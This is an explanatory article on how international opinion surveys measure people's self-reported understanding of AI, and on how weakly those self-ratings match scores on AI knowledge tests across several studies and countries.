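# Do people who say they understand AI understand it? Reading self-reported knowledge in opinion surveys across countries

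## How surveys ask people what they know about AI

Opinion surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) ask people in many countries the same questions: what they have heard about the technology, how well they understand it, whether they use it, and whom they trust to regulate it. Polling companies, research institutes and universities run these surveys, and officials, companies and journalists quote the results as evidence of what the public knows and wants.

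In the 2026 round of a yearly survey by Ipsos, an international polling company, 72% of people in 32 countries said they have a good understanding of AI. Ipsos presented the statement "I have a good understanding of what artificial intelligence is" and counted the people who agreed, without testing their knowledge. Such an answer is a self-rated understanding, meaning a person's own statement of how well they understand or know AI. Perhaps most of the 72% are right about themselves, but a policymaker working on an AI law would need other evidence to conclude that seven people in ten are informed and to weigh their views on regulation accordingly.

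### Who runs the surveys

At least four survey programmes each ask people in more than twenty countries about their knowledge of AI or their awareness of it (how much they say they have heard or read about it).

Ipsos has run its AI Monitor every year since 2022. In 2025 it surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The list of countries has changed over the years, which can shift the average even if no one's answers change. For example, if each country counts equally, adding two countries at 90% to thirty that average 68% would raise the average to 69.4%.

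The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American organisation funded mainly by the Pew Charitable Trusts, asks about AI in its Global Attitudes Survey. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on 28,333 adults in 24 countries. Pew interviewed them between January and April 2025, by telephone in thirteen countries, face to face in ten and through a standing panel in Australia. Pew asked 5,023 Americans the awareness question that June.

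Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) at the University of Melbourne covered more countries than Pew or Ipsos. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* reports their online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, with a little over 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The university and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, funded the work, though the researchers state that they worked independently. They had run smaller rounds in Australia alone in 2020, then in five countries, and then in 17 in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT.

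The newest AI questions also cover the most countries. Gallup, the American polling company, worked with Microsoft to add them to its World Poll in more than 140 countries in 2026 (Lau and Nugroho, *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*). Results for 37 countries appeared on 22 September in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026). In 34 of them, adults with positive feelings about AI outnumbered those with negative feelings (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). On average, 57% of adults had never used AI (ABC Color, 2026, *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA*).

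Five days before Gallup released its results, Pew published a 37-country survey whose headline pointed the other way. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) does not contradict Gallup's results, because its headline is about jobs and Gallup asked about feelings such as happiness and worry. Gallup also used a separate yes/no question for each feeling, so a person could say yes to several. Still, readers who saw only one headline would get a different impression of public opinion depending on which one they saw.

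For the same reason, it is worth checking who sponsored a survey. KPMG advises companies on AI and Microsoft sells it. Whoever plans a survey chooses the questions and the headline, and both can favour a sponsor even when every number is correct. These business interests are no reason to think that anyone altered an answer.

### The wording, and what a yes commits people to

The main questions look like this side by side.

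| Source and type of question | Wording | Answers on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, self-rated understanding | "I have a good understanding of what artificial intelligence is" | Agree or disagree | 72% agree (2026) |
| Poushter and colleagues, awareness | "Have you heard or read … about artificial intelligence?" | A lot; a little; nothing at all | 34%, 47%, 14% (medians of 25 countries) |
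| Gillespie and colleagues, self-rated understanding | "To what extent do you feel you know about AI?" and three similar items | Five steps, from "not at all" to "to a very large extent" | 48% low, 31% moderate, 21% high |
| Gillespie and colleagues, self-rated skill | "I can…" choose the right AI tool for a task, and three similar items | Seven steps, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" | 60% agree |
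| Gillespie and colleagues, knowledge test | Does each of three common technologies use AI? | Uses it or does not | 36% unaware, on average |

People who agree with the Ipsos statement are saying that their understanding of AI is good by their own standard. An engineer who knows how much about these systems is still unknown might honestly disagree, while a teenager who chats with one every evening might honestly agree. Ipsos also offers a statement that is easier to check, "I know which types of products and services use artificial intelligence". In the 2025 data that Stanford HAI reproduces, 68% agreed that they understood what AI is and 53% that they knew which products use it. So at least 15% of respondents claimed a good understanding of AI without claiming to know which products use it.

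A person who answers "a lot" to Pew is claiming to have been exposed to the subject, but not to understand it. They could have heard a great deal about AI, much of it wrong. Pew's interviewers also first read out a short definition that described AI as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do" and gave recognizing speech or pictures as the example, so even people who had never heard the term had a rough idea of it before answering.

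The Melbourne team asked people about their understanding before showing them a definition of AI, so each person rated their knowledge of whatever they took AI to be. This order is probably better for finding out what ideas people already have about AI but worse for comparing them, since two people with equal scores may have had different things in mind. Gallup defines AI by its uses (writing text, making images, answering questions) and names particular tools, a choice it made after test interviews in four countries.

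Besides the item in the table, Gillespie and colleagues asked people to what extent they "feel informed about how AI is used", "think you understand when AI is being used" and "feel you have the skills and knowledge necessary to use AI tools appropriately". People who score high are therefore reporting that they feel informed and have some confidence in using AI tools. Unlike an agree/disagree count, the scale has a middle, so the share of people who count as knowledgeable depends on where the line is drawn. The team reports that about half of people have limited knowledge of AI, and its country comparisons count everyone at "moderate" or above as having knowledge, which gives 52%. Counting only the high scorers gives 21%. Both "half the public knows about AI" and "one person in five does" are fair descriptions of the same answers. People with modest knowledge have to either agree or disagree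 with the Ipsos statement, and the results don't show how reluctantly they chose.

Other items ask people whether they agree with "I can…" statements about their abilities. For example, 55% agreed that they could "evaluate the accuracy of AI responses". More people claim to use AI effectively (60%) than claim at least moderate knowledge of it (52%). The Melbourne team's explanation is that chatbots are easy to use without training, which is quite believable. But some of the eight-point gap may come from the form of the questions, since the knowledge items ask for an amount while the ability items ask for agreement and count "somewhat agree" as a yes.

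Only a knowledge test, a set of questions with right and wrong answers, gives researchers answers they can mark. The Melbourne survey includes a very short one. It asked people whether they had used social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition, and whether each uses AI. Ninety per cent used social media, and 47% did not know that AI plays a part in it. All three technologies do use AI, so a person who says yes to everything gets full marks. The test needs some items where the right answer is no.

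Gallup also uses its awareness question as a filter. People who have not heard of AI skip the questions about using it and about their attitudes to it. This is sensible, since their answers would mean little, but it makes the results easy to misquote. If half the adults in a country have never heard of AI and 60% of the rest are positive about it, only 30% of all adults are positive. Before quoting an attitude figure from the World Poll, it is worth checking whether it is a share of all adults or only of those who have heard of AI.

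### From a statement to "AI literacy"

Most policymakers see these figures in compendiums, which label them differently from the original questionnaire. Stanford HAI presents the Ipsos answers as "self-reported AI literacy". Literacy ordinarily means an ability that can be tested, and Ipsos did not test respondents' abilities. The label is accurate as long as people who quote it keep the words "self-reported".

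Survey summaries do not always preserve what respondents were asked. Gillespie and colleagues write in their summary that "AI literacy is higher in emerging economies", but they base this on more people there believing they can use AI effectively and more reporting that they have had training. A smaller change appears on the same page of the AI Index, which describes over half of respondents as understanding "which products and services to use", but the Ipsos statement was about which products use AI. Interpreting any such figure therefore starts with finding the wording that respondents read or heard.

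### Reading the percentages

A few ideas from survey practice come up constantly in judging these numbers.

A sample of about a thousand people can represent a country of fifty million if the way the survey firm chooses them does not systematically miss anyone. In practice it always misses some people, and firms partly correct for this by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others. If adults under 30 are 20% of a population but 10% of the sample, the firm counts each of them twice and each older person about 0.89 times (80/90). If 68% of the young and 40% of the rest say they understand AI, weighting raises the overall result from 42.8% to 45.6%. Weighting works only for traits that the firm has measured, and only if the young people it reached resemble those it did not.

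The margin of error is the amount by which a result may miss the truth through the luck of the draw. For a random sample of *n* people and a share *p*, the usual formula is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a sample of 1,000 people and a share of 50%, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points either way. If the firm repeated the draw many times, about 95% of the samples would give a share within 3.1 points of the true one. For Pew's 5,023 Americans, the formula gives 1.4 points, but Pew reports 1.6 because weighting respondents unequally reduces precision. That makes its sample about as precise as one of 3,750 equally weighted people.

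The margin-of-error formula gives about 0.6 of a percentage point for the 2025 Ipsos sample of 23,216 people. That figure is nearly useless here because it covers only chance in random selection, not errors from vague questions, respondents who overstate their knowledge, or people who never responded. Even Pew's American panel, which recruits from random addresses, has a response rate of 3% after counting everyone who declined or dropped out along the way.

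Pew's 34% who have heard "a lot" about AI is a median, the figure for the middle country when all 25 are ranked. India counts as much as Greece despite its far larger population, so the median describes a typical country in the survey and cannot be read as a share of the world's people.

A response style is a habit of answering in a certain way regardless of the question. Some people agree with most statements, some avoid the ends of a scale, and some choose the highest option. Pew checks for crude cases, such as people who always choose the first or last option, and dropped three Americans from its June survey after these checks. The checks miss milder habits, which distort results most when people across a whole country share them, because the habit then looks like a national opinion.

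Correlation measures how closely two things move together, on a scale from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (perfect step). Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's income per head and the share of its adults who had heard a lot about AI. That is strong, but there are exceptions such as South Korea, a rich country where only 21% had. Because the correlation compares countries, it does not show that richer people within a country have heard more, or that money causes awareness. Among individuals, Gillespie and colleagues report a correlation of 0.48 between rating one's own knowledge and skill highly and wanting to learn more about AI, and they suggest a virtuous circle in which confident people grow more eager to learn. They may well be right, but people who give high ratings on every question would produce a correlation like this even if knowledge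 and curiosity were unrelated.

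## Comparing self-ratings with tests of knowledge

A few research teams have given the same people both a self-rating questionnaire and a knowledge test about AI, then calculated the correlation between the two scores. In all but the smallest studies, the overall correlations range from 0.04 to 0.27. On average, people who rate themselves higher score slightly higher on the test, but a person's self-rating is a poor predictor of their test score.

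Few studies give the same people both a self-rating and a test, partly because few tests exist. In *A systematic review of AI literacy scales*, Lintner (2024) found 16 scales, which are fixed sets of questions that yield a score. Thirteen consist of self-ratings and three are tests. The Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS), which is unrelated to the company Meta, is typical of the thirteen. People rate themselves from 0 to 10 on statements such as "I know definitions of artificial intelligence". One of the three tests has 31 questions written for university students, including "What can weak AI NOT do?", which has four possible answers, one of them correct.

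### What a correlation of 0.27 means

*Perceived and demonstrated generative AI literacy in engineering problem solving* (Liu, Zhang and Pan, 2026) reports the highest overall correlation between self-ratings and test scores, 0.265, though sampling error could put the true figure anywhere between about 0.21 and 0.32. The study covered 1,206 mechanical engineering students at three universities in eastern China, all of whom had used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The students first rated from 1 to 5 how well each of 20 statements described their skill with it, such as being able to notice inconsistent units in an answer. They then answered 12 multiple-choice questions about engineering situations. In one, they had to notice that an AI had analysed a beam fixed at one end as though it rested on supports at both ends.

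Squaring a correlation gives the shared variance, the proportion of the variation in one score that the other accounts for. Here it is 0.265 × 0.265, so students' self-ratings accounted for only about 7% of the variation in their test scores.

The average student got 7.4 of the 12 questions right, and the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from that average) was 2.84 questions. Someone guessing a student's score without any other information would typically be off by that much. Knowing the student's self-rating reduces the typical error by a tenth of a question, to 2.74. A student whose self-rating was one standard deviation above average would score about three quarters of a question more than the average student.

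It may be easier to think about pairs. If both scores follow a bell curve and *r* is the correlation between them, the chance that the higher self-rater of two people also has the higher test score is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

For *r* = 0.265 this comes to 0.585. So if you picked two of these students at random, the one with the higher self-rating would also have the higher test score about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. This ignores ties, which are common on a 12-question test. The figure would be 67 for a correlation of 0.5 and 86 for a correlation of 0.9.

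The correlation is weak partly because a short test measures knowledge only roughly. Liu and colleagues report a reliability of 0.72 for their test and 0.885 for their questionnaire, where 1 would mean no random error. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which gives 0.265 / 0.80, or about 0.33. Without random error, the shared variance would be about 11% instead of 7%.

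The same pattern appears outside AI. Liu and colleagues describe their result as consistent with wider evidence that people have only moderate insight into their own abilities.

### The other paired studies

Most of the other studies found weaker agreement. Koch, Carolus and colleagues (2024), in *Meta AI literacy scale*, gave MAILS and the 31-question test to 120 adults in Germany to check that the questionnaire measured what it was meant to. They expected a high correlation but found one of 0.21 overall. The correlation was 0.25 for statements about knowing and understanding AI. For statements about using AI, detecting it and weighing its ethics, it was between 0.12 and 0.17, too low to distinguish from zero in a sample of 120. People's ratings of their knowledge therefore matched their test scores somewhat better than their ratings of their skills did, which slightly favours survey questions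 that ask directly about understanding. Oddly, the strongest correlation with the test score (0.41) was for statements about staying in control of one's emotions while using AI, which do not mention knowledge.

Markus and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, built a longer test called AICOS. They gave 107 questions to 514 adults in Germany, recruited through Prolific, an online panel of paid research participants, and kept 51 of the questions. Participants also rated themselves on a ten-statement version of MAILS. Their self-ratings had almost no correlation with their test scores (0.04). The test scores correlated at 0.58 with a set of questions taken from other AI tests and at 0.42 with a short computer science quiz, so the test was measuring something real that the self-ratings did not capture.

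The two teams interpreted their results in opposite ways. Koch and colleagues took their correlation of 0.21 as support for the questionnaire, since its scores should rise with knowledge. Markus and colleagues took their correlation of 0.04 as support for the test, since they held that perceived and actual knowledge should be separate and had set 0.20 as the highest correlation they would accept. Both interpretations make sense for someone building an instrument, but the second is a problem for someone reading an opinion survey, because it treats a self-rating as a measure of something other than knowledge.

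Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined these two correlations with a third of 0.05, from 2,131 German-speaking adults who took a 12-question version of AICOS. The pooled correlation is 0.055, with a range of uncertainty from −0.05 to 0.16, so it is compatible with no relation. All three studies come from one research programme and used versions of MAILS, so the pooled figure may not hold for other questionnaires. Verí also noticed that the published significance level for the largest study does not fit a correlation of 0.05 among 2,131 people. It would fit a calculation on about a thousand of them, though there could be another explanation.

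*Incoming Engineering Students' GenAI Literacy* (Das, Thompson and Bego, 2026) surveyed 212 engineering students in their first week at the University of Louisville in the United States. The correlation between their answers to ten self-rating questions and their scores on 11 test questions was 0.07, again indistinguishable from zero. Students who had used generative AI more rated themselves higher than the others (0.68 against 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1) but got fewer test questions right (55% against 60%).

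Das and colleagues conclude that frequent use may build confidence without building technical understanding. This seems plausible, but the evidence is weak. Five percentage points on an 11-question test is about half a question, and the difference in experience accounted for only about 2% of the differences in scores. The "high experience" group also included few heavy users, since only nine of the 212 students chose either of the top two levels of use. The test was imprecise, with a reliability of 0.53, but correcting for that raises the correlation from 0.07 to about 0.11, so a better test would probably not have changed the main finding.

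Teachers' self-ratings matched their test scores no better than engineers' did. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan, using a test that set AI in classroom situations. For example, teachers had to pick the task that best suits a high "temperature", a chatbot setting that makes answers more varied. The team sorted the self-ratings into four groups and the test questions into three, and the twelve correlations between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. The highest was between teachers' ratings of their own grasp of AI concepts and their scores on the conceptual questions, which fits the pattern in the MAILS study.

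A seventh study, *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026), found a negative correlation (−0.39) between students' ratings of their own AI literacy and their scores on five multiple-choice questions. The p-value was about 0.21, meaning that if there were no relation at all, chance would produce a correlation at least this large about one time in five. These two figures imply a sample of only about a dozen students, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.2. It is better to leave this study out of the count than to cite it as evidence of overconfidence.

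The table applies the formula for pairs to the other six.

| Study | People | Correlation | Higher self-rater also scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1,206 engineering students, China | 0.265 | 59 times in 100 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 288 teachers, Taiwan | 0.07 to 0.24 | 52 to 58 |
| Koch and colleagues | 120 adults, Germany | 0.21 | 57 |
| Das and colleagues | 212 engineering students, United States | 0.07 | 52 |
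| Short AICOS, reported by Verí | 2,131 German-speaking adults | 0.05 | 52 |
| Markus and colleagues | 514 adults, Germany | 0.04 | 51 |

### How far students can stand in for the public

Two of the six samples are entirely students, and the teachers are an educated group too. Students on one kind of course know similar amounts, and when knowledge varies little within a sample, self-ratings tend to correlate less with test scores. A survey of all adults would include both people who have never thought about AI and people who build it, so it would probably find a higher correlation.

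How much higher the correlation would be among all adults depends on how much more their knowledge varies. If the spread of knowledge is twice as wide among all adults as among the Chinese engineering students, and ratings rise with knowledge at the same rate in both groups, the correlation of 0.265 would become about 0.48. In a pair of people, the one with the higher self-rating would then score higher on the test 66 times in 100. Self-ratings would still be a weak guide to what an individual knows, but a good deal better than in the student studies.

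The samples of adults show no sign of such a rise. The two AICOS samples are the broadest in the table and have the lowest correlations. Participants in the first were 18 to 74 years old, and those with more education scored higher on the test (a correlation of 0.31), so there were differences in knowledge that self-ratings could have reflected. However, their average age was only 33, and a fifth worked in computing or data science, so I would not treat the sample as representative of the German public.

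The people in these studies also took the tests on their own computers. Liu and colleagues told students to work without AI or other help but could not check whether they did. Students who looked up answers would have scored higher than they could have on their own, which would weaken the correlation between self-ratings and scores if modest and confident students were equally likely to do it.

### Who overrates themselves

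The correlation between self-ratings and test scores does not show whether people overrate themselves on average. If everyone claimed to know twice as much as they do, the correlation would still be 1. If half the people overrated themselves and the other half underrated themselves, the correlation could be near zero even though the average self-rating was exactly right.

Zhang and colleagues looked for both overrating and underrating by sorting their teachers into six profiles with similar combinations of self-ratings and test scores. In one profile, 43 teachers rated themselves high and scored lower. In another, 59 rated themselves low and scored about average, so the underraters outnumbered the overraters. A further 40 rated themselves fairly high and scored high, 47 rated themselves as average and did well on the test, and the remaining 99 fell into two profiles near the average on both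 measures. When the team separated teachers by whether they had earlier AI training, overrating appeared only among those with some training, and it was mild. Perhaps people on a short course learn enough vocabulary to feel informed before they gain the knowledge, though the study cannot show that training caused the overrating.

Profiles like these face a statistical objection, which led Liu and colleagues to remove a similar analysis from their own paper. When two scores are weakly correlated, for whatever reason, many people will score high on one and middling on the other. With a correlation of 0.24 and both scores on a common scale, about 42% of people would have a gap of more than one standard deviation between their two scores, half in each direction. Noise in the test alone can produce some of these gaps, so a profile of "overestimators" contains some people who misjudge themselves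 and others whose test scores understate what they know.

The profiles also define an overrater by comparison with the other teachers in the sample, so the analysis cannot show whether the teachers as a group overrate themselves. The Louisville figures cannot show this for students either. Students' self-ratings averaged 0.64 and their test scores 0.58, but the first number is a position between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree" and the second is a share of correct answers, so the difference between them is not meaningful. Harder questions would have widened the gap without any change in how the students rated themselves.

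Asking people to guess how many questions they got right puts their self-rating in the same units as their score, so a guess of 9 can be compared directly with a score of 7. But if people solve logic puzzles with a chatbot's help and then guess too high, they have only overestimated their results on the puzzles. The guess does not show whether they know how chatbots work. To check survey answers about understanding AI, researchers would need people to guess their scores on a test of AI knowledge.

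### What self-ratings are good for

One argument for self-ratings is that they correlate with other things worth measuring. In the study by Koch and colleagues, people's MAILS scores correlated at 0.49 with how much they used AI and at 0.42 with how much they tried to learn about it, both at least double their correlation with the test. In a separate sample of 149 people, almost all in the United Kingdom, the correlation with a positive attitude to AI was 0.55. These measures are also self-reports, so people who give high ratings to everything will have pushed the correlations up. Still, a self-rating may be better than a test for finding out who feels comfortable with AI or would sign up for a course. Verí also recommends self-reports for measuring confidence and tests for measuring knowledge.

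Tests have faults too. Lintner warns that some questions in the 31-question test, especially those about typical uses of AI, may need changing as the technology develops. For example, the accepted answer to the question about what weak AI cannot do may become wrong, and someone who follows the news closely could then lose a mark for giving the correct one.

Another complaint is that tests favor people who know the vocabulary. The Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test, or GLAT, developed at Monash University in Australia, has 20 multiple-choice questions for students (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024, *GLAT*). Zhang and colleagues point out that some cover tokenization (how a model splits text into pieces) and retrieval-augmented generation (having a model look up documents before it answers). A teacher can use a chatbot sensibly for years without meeting either term. Das and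 colleagues left out some of the technical questions for similar reasons. They also took nine questions from a test designed for teachers but had to discard them all, because students who got one right were hardly more likely to get the others right.

Knowledge of AI is not obviously a single thing that a test can measure. SAIL4ALL, one of the three tests in Lintner's review, is meant for the general public and has 56 statements about what AI is, what it can do, how it works and how people should use it. In one version people mark each statement true or false. In the other they say how far they agree with it, which makes the test resemble an opinion survey. Lintner gives the questions mixed ratings for how well they work together as a scale, and Verí argues against combining them into a single score. A person could therefore be well informed about what AI can do but badly informed about how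 it works, and they couldn't report that in a survey with only one question about "understanding".

Tests can also miss practical skill. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes a competition in which participants took a general knowledge test, answered questions about realistic work scenarios, and completed a series of applied tasks. Scores on the scenario questions predicted performance on some of the applied tasks better than knowledge test scores did, though the knowledge test better predicted how well participants explained their choices in writing.

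These are good reasons not to treat a test score as the truth about someone, but weaker reasons to use a self-rating instead. Whenever researchers have compared both with the quality of people's work, test scores have matched it more closely. Liu and colleagues gave their students two AI-written engineering solutions, each with a serious mistake. One used the wrong formula for a shaft under twisting, and the other recommended an aluminium alloy for a welded bracket by the sea only because it was strong. Students had to find the mistake, say what needed checking and propose a correction. Their marks correlated at 0.40 with their test scores and at 0.095 with their self-ratings. Part of the first correlation must come from the engineering knowledge that both the test and the tasks drew on. That overlap does not explain why the second is so low, and students who described themselves as good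 at checking AI output were barely better at it than the others.

Jin and colleagues found a similar result in a smaller study, in which 83 participants did tasks with a chatbot's help. GLAT scores predicted how well participants did, but their ratings of their own skill with ChatGPT did not.

A self-rating is reasonable evidence that someone uses AI and feels confident with it, but poor evidence that they would notice its mistakes. A ministry planning AI courses could use self-ratings to find people who feel left behind, but a regulator relying on users to catch an AI system's mistakes would need something closer to a test.

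### From individuals to whole countries

Opinion surveys report averages over a thousand people or more, so self-ratings that are too high by chance cancel out others that are too low. A question that is nearly useless for judging one person can therefore still be useful for comparing countries, and a low correlation between individuals' self-ratings and test scores does not by itself discredit a country's average.

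Suppose, for example, people in one country know more about AI than people in another, by one standard deviation on average, and self-ratings follow knowledge as weakly as they did among the Chinese students. The average self-ratings would then differ by 0.265 of a standard deviation. With a random sample of 1,000 people in each country, the standard error of that difference (the typical error from random sampling) is about 0.045, so the difference would be easy to detect.

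But the survey would detect any other difference of that size just as easily. On the five-step scale that the Chinese students used, 0.265 of a standard deviation is about 0.14 of a step. If people in one country tended to rate themselves 0.14 of a step higher on average without knowing more, they would appear to know more by a whole standard deviation. Random errors cancel in a large sample, but habits and standards that a whole country shares do not.

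In the Melbourne survey, Gillespie and colleagues found that 64% of people in emerging economies rated their knowledge of AI as at least moderate, against 46% in advanced economies. On a bell curve, this is a gap of about 0.46 standard deviations in self-ratings. If differences in knowledge alone produced that gap, and ratings followed knowledge at the rate found among the Chinese students, the gap in knowledge would have to be 0.46 / 0.265, or about 1.7 standard deviations. The average person in an emerging economy would then know more about AI than 96% of people in advanced economies. With the higher correlation of 0.48 from the calculation for all adults, the figure would still be 83%.

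That is very hard to believe. Knowledge may account for part of the 18-point difference, since more people in the emerging economies also reported having had some AI training. But most of the difference probably comes from other things that raise a whole group's ratings, such as greater confidence, a different idea of what counts as knowing about AI, or the kind of people who join online surveys in each place. The exact percentages are rough because the calculation uses a correlation from one group of students, but they show how large the difference in knowledge would have to be if we took the self-ratings at face value.

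The survey's own knowledge check does not settle the matter, because yes was the right answer for all three technologies. If people in one group of countries are readier to say yes, they will appear better informed on both the check and their self-ratings.

In the survey, about 52% of people claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI, and about 53% knew that social media uses it. These similar totals do not show that the same people are in both groups. If self-ratings and knowledge were unrelated, about 24% of people would claim knowledge and get the question wrong, and about 25% would claim little knowledge and get it right. Self-ratings would then put about half of the respondents in the wrong group, even though the totals matched.

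A survey that gave a random sample of a country's adults both a self-rating and a knowledge test would answer the question directly. The study of the short AICOS test comes closest so far. It provides norms for German-speaking adults, whose median score is 8 out of 12, but it used MAILS for its self-ratings, which pollsters don't use. The survey in *Consumer Preferences for AI-Based Smart Home Medical Emergency Detection Among German Adults* used wording more similar to the pollsters'. Participants took the 31-question test and rated their agreement with "I have a solid understanding of artificial intelligence", which is almost the same as the Ipsos statement.

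Knowledge tests can also be given to large samples. In *Generative AI Literacy of Incoming American College Students*, Finney, Mehou and colleagues gave GLAT to 6,746 new students at two American universities, several times the number of people Ipsos or Pew interviews in a typical country. Twelve questions take a few minutes. An international survey that added them in even a few of its countries could show how closely its self-ratings follow knowledge, and whether they do so equally well in each country.

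## Checking who was interviewed

Averaging a thousand people's answers cancels out many individual errors, but it cannot recover the answers of people the survey never reached. This matters for AI surveys because Ipsos and Pew rank the same countries in nearly opposite order. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 89% of respondents in Indonesia, 83% in South Africa and 82% in India agreed that they have a good understanding of AI. Japan came last of 32 countries, with 48%. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries how much they had heard or read about AI. Japan came first, with 53% answering "a lot", compared with 30% in South Africa, 18% in Indonesia and 14% in India.

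### The two rankings side by side

Those two sets of answers are a year apart, which could matter because AI changes so quickly. The previous round of the Ipsos survey allows a fairer comparison because Ipsos (2025) interviewed people between 21 March and 4 April 2025, while Pew was also interviewing in most of its countries. The table shows the 21 countries in both surveys. The first column of figures is the share who told Ipsos that they have a good understanding of AI, and the second is the share who told Poushter and colleagues at Pew that they had heard or read a lot about it.

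| Country | Good understanding | Heard a lot | How Pew interviewed | Whom the Ipsos sample represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 91% | 18% | Face to face | Better-connected people |
| South Africa | 77% | 30% | Face to face | Better-connected people |
| Mexico | 75% | 19% | Face to face | Better-connected people |
| Netherlands | 75% | 46% | Phone | Adults under 75 |
| Hungary | 74% | 38% | Phone | Adults under 75 |
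| Turkey | 73% | 19% | Face to face | Better-connected people |
| South Korea | 70% | 21% | Phone | Adults under 75 |
| India | 67% | 14% | Face to face | Upper and middle urban classes |
| Australia | 67% | 44% | Standing panel | Adults under 75 |
| Poland | 67% | 34% | Phone | Adults under 75 |
| Brazil | 66% | 22% | Face to face | Better-connected people |
| Argentina | 66% | 24% | Face to face | Adults under 75 |
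| United States | 66% | 47% | Standing panel | Adults under 75 |
| Spain | 66% | 30% | Phone | Adults under 75 |
| Sweden | 65% | 46% | Phone | Adults under 75 |
| United Kingdom | 64% | 41% | Phone | Adults under 75 |
| Canada | 59% | 41% | Phone | Adults under 75 |
| Germany | 59% | 51% | Phone | Adults under 75 |
| France | 59% | 52% | Phone | Adults under 75 |
| Italy | 50% | 45% | Phone | Adults under 75 |
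| Japan | 41% | 53% | Phone | Adults under 75 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.61. The 2026 Ipsos figures, which add Israel to the comparison, give about −0.7, so the year's gap between the surveys does not explain the negative correlation. Pew's top three countries (Japan, France and Germany) are all among the lowest five in the Ipsos column. The comparison covers only 21 countries, and leaving out the two extremes, Indonesia and Japan, weakens the correlation to −0.48. Even that is surprising, because one would expect a country where more people have heard a lot about a subject to have more people who understand it, or at least not fewer.

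Three possible causes remain. Ipsos and Pew reached different people, they asked different questions, and people in some countries may be more inclined than others to agree with a statement or rate themselves highly. The first is the easiest to check because both organisations publish how they found their respondents.

### Whom each survey could reach

Coverage is the share and kind of people in a population that a survey can reach. Ipsos interviews people online, so in most countries its survey covers only people who use the internet. In 2025, Ipsos described its samples in 12 of 30 countries as "more urban, more educated, and/or more affluent" than the population, and asked readers to treat those results as the views of the more "connected" part of the country. In 2026, it gave a similar warning for 15 countries, including India and Indonesia.

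Pew's interviewers worked face to face in most of the poorer countries, including India, so people without an internet connection or a phone could take part. After hearing a one-sentence definition of AI, 35% of Indian adults told Poushter and colleagues that they had heard nothing at all about it, and another 19% did not know or did not answer. Together they make up more than half of the country's adults, and an online survey would probably have missed most of them.

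India also shows how much a change of sample can move a figure. In 2025 Ipsos interviewed about 2,200 Indians, some 1,800 of them face to face, from the upper and middle classes of cities and towns, and 67% said they had a good understanding of AI. For 2026, Ipsos (2026) replaced this with 1,000 online interviews in "NCCS A", the top grade in Indian market researchers' classification of households, and the share rose to 82%. The average across all countries rose by only about five points, so perhaps ten of India's 15 points need an explanation other than Indians learning more about AI. The richer sample is the obvious explanation, though answering on a screen instead of to an interviewer may have contributed.

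Ipsos discloses the limits of its sample, but not in its headline. *71% Indians Say AI's Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental Costs* (2026) refers to "Indians" in the title and "Urban Indians" in the text, and the chief executive of Ipsos India explains only at the end that the views are those of a higher social and economic class. A journalist who reads only the title may apply the result to all 1.4 billion Indians.

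A survey by the research firm Forrester makes it a little easier to separate the effect of the sample from that of the question. According to Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety*, Forrester found that 95% of urban Indians know about AI, against 65% of Australians. Pew's figures for people who have heard at least a little about AI are 46% in India and 97% in Australia. Both organisations asked about awareness, so the difference between hearing about AI and understanding it cannot explain the reversed order. The obvious reason for the gap in India is that Forrester surveyed big cities and Pew surveyed the whole country. The 32-point gap in Australia, a rich country where nearly everyone is online, probably comes from the wording, since knowing about AI is a stronger claim than having heard a little about it.

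The mode of interviewing (face to face, by phone or online) can also change a person's answers. People may be more embarrassed to admit ignorance to an interviewer than to a screen. Such embarrassment would raise Pew's figures in the countries where it interviewed face to face, so it cannot explain why those figures are among Pew's lowest. The share of people who had heard a lot about AI was between 12% and 36% in the ten face-to-face countries, and 30% or more in every phone country except South Korea. But the face-to-face countries are also mostly the poorer ones, so nobody can tell from these data how much of the difference comes from mode and how much from wealth.

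### Why weighting does not bring the missing people back

A shortage of villagers or poorer people in a sample can distort the results even though Ipsos weights each country's sample to match the latest census.

In an invented country, 40% of adults live in cities and 60% in villages. Everyone in the cities is online, but only a quarter of the villagers are. Among city people, 80% say they understand AI, compared with 70% of online villagers and 15% of offline villagers. An online panel with nine city people for every villager would show 79%. To correct for the shortage of villagers, the polling firm counts each of them six times and each city person about 0.44 times. That restores the 40/60 split and brings the result down to 74%, but the true figure for the country is 49%.

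Weighting failed here because the villagers in the panel were unlike the villagers outside it. The firm used the connected villagers' answers to represent all the others, and it had no data that could reveal the mistake. Weighting only changes how much each collected answer counts, so it could not add the answers of people who had no chance of being asked. A larger sample would not have helped, since it would only have contained more connected villagers.

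The size of this error follows from a short formula. If a survey covers a share *c* of the population, and a proportion *A* of the covered people and *B* of the others would say yes, the survey overshoots by

$$(1-c)\,(A-B)$$

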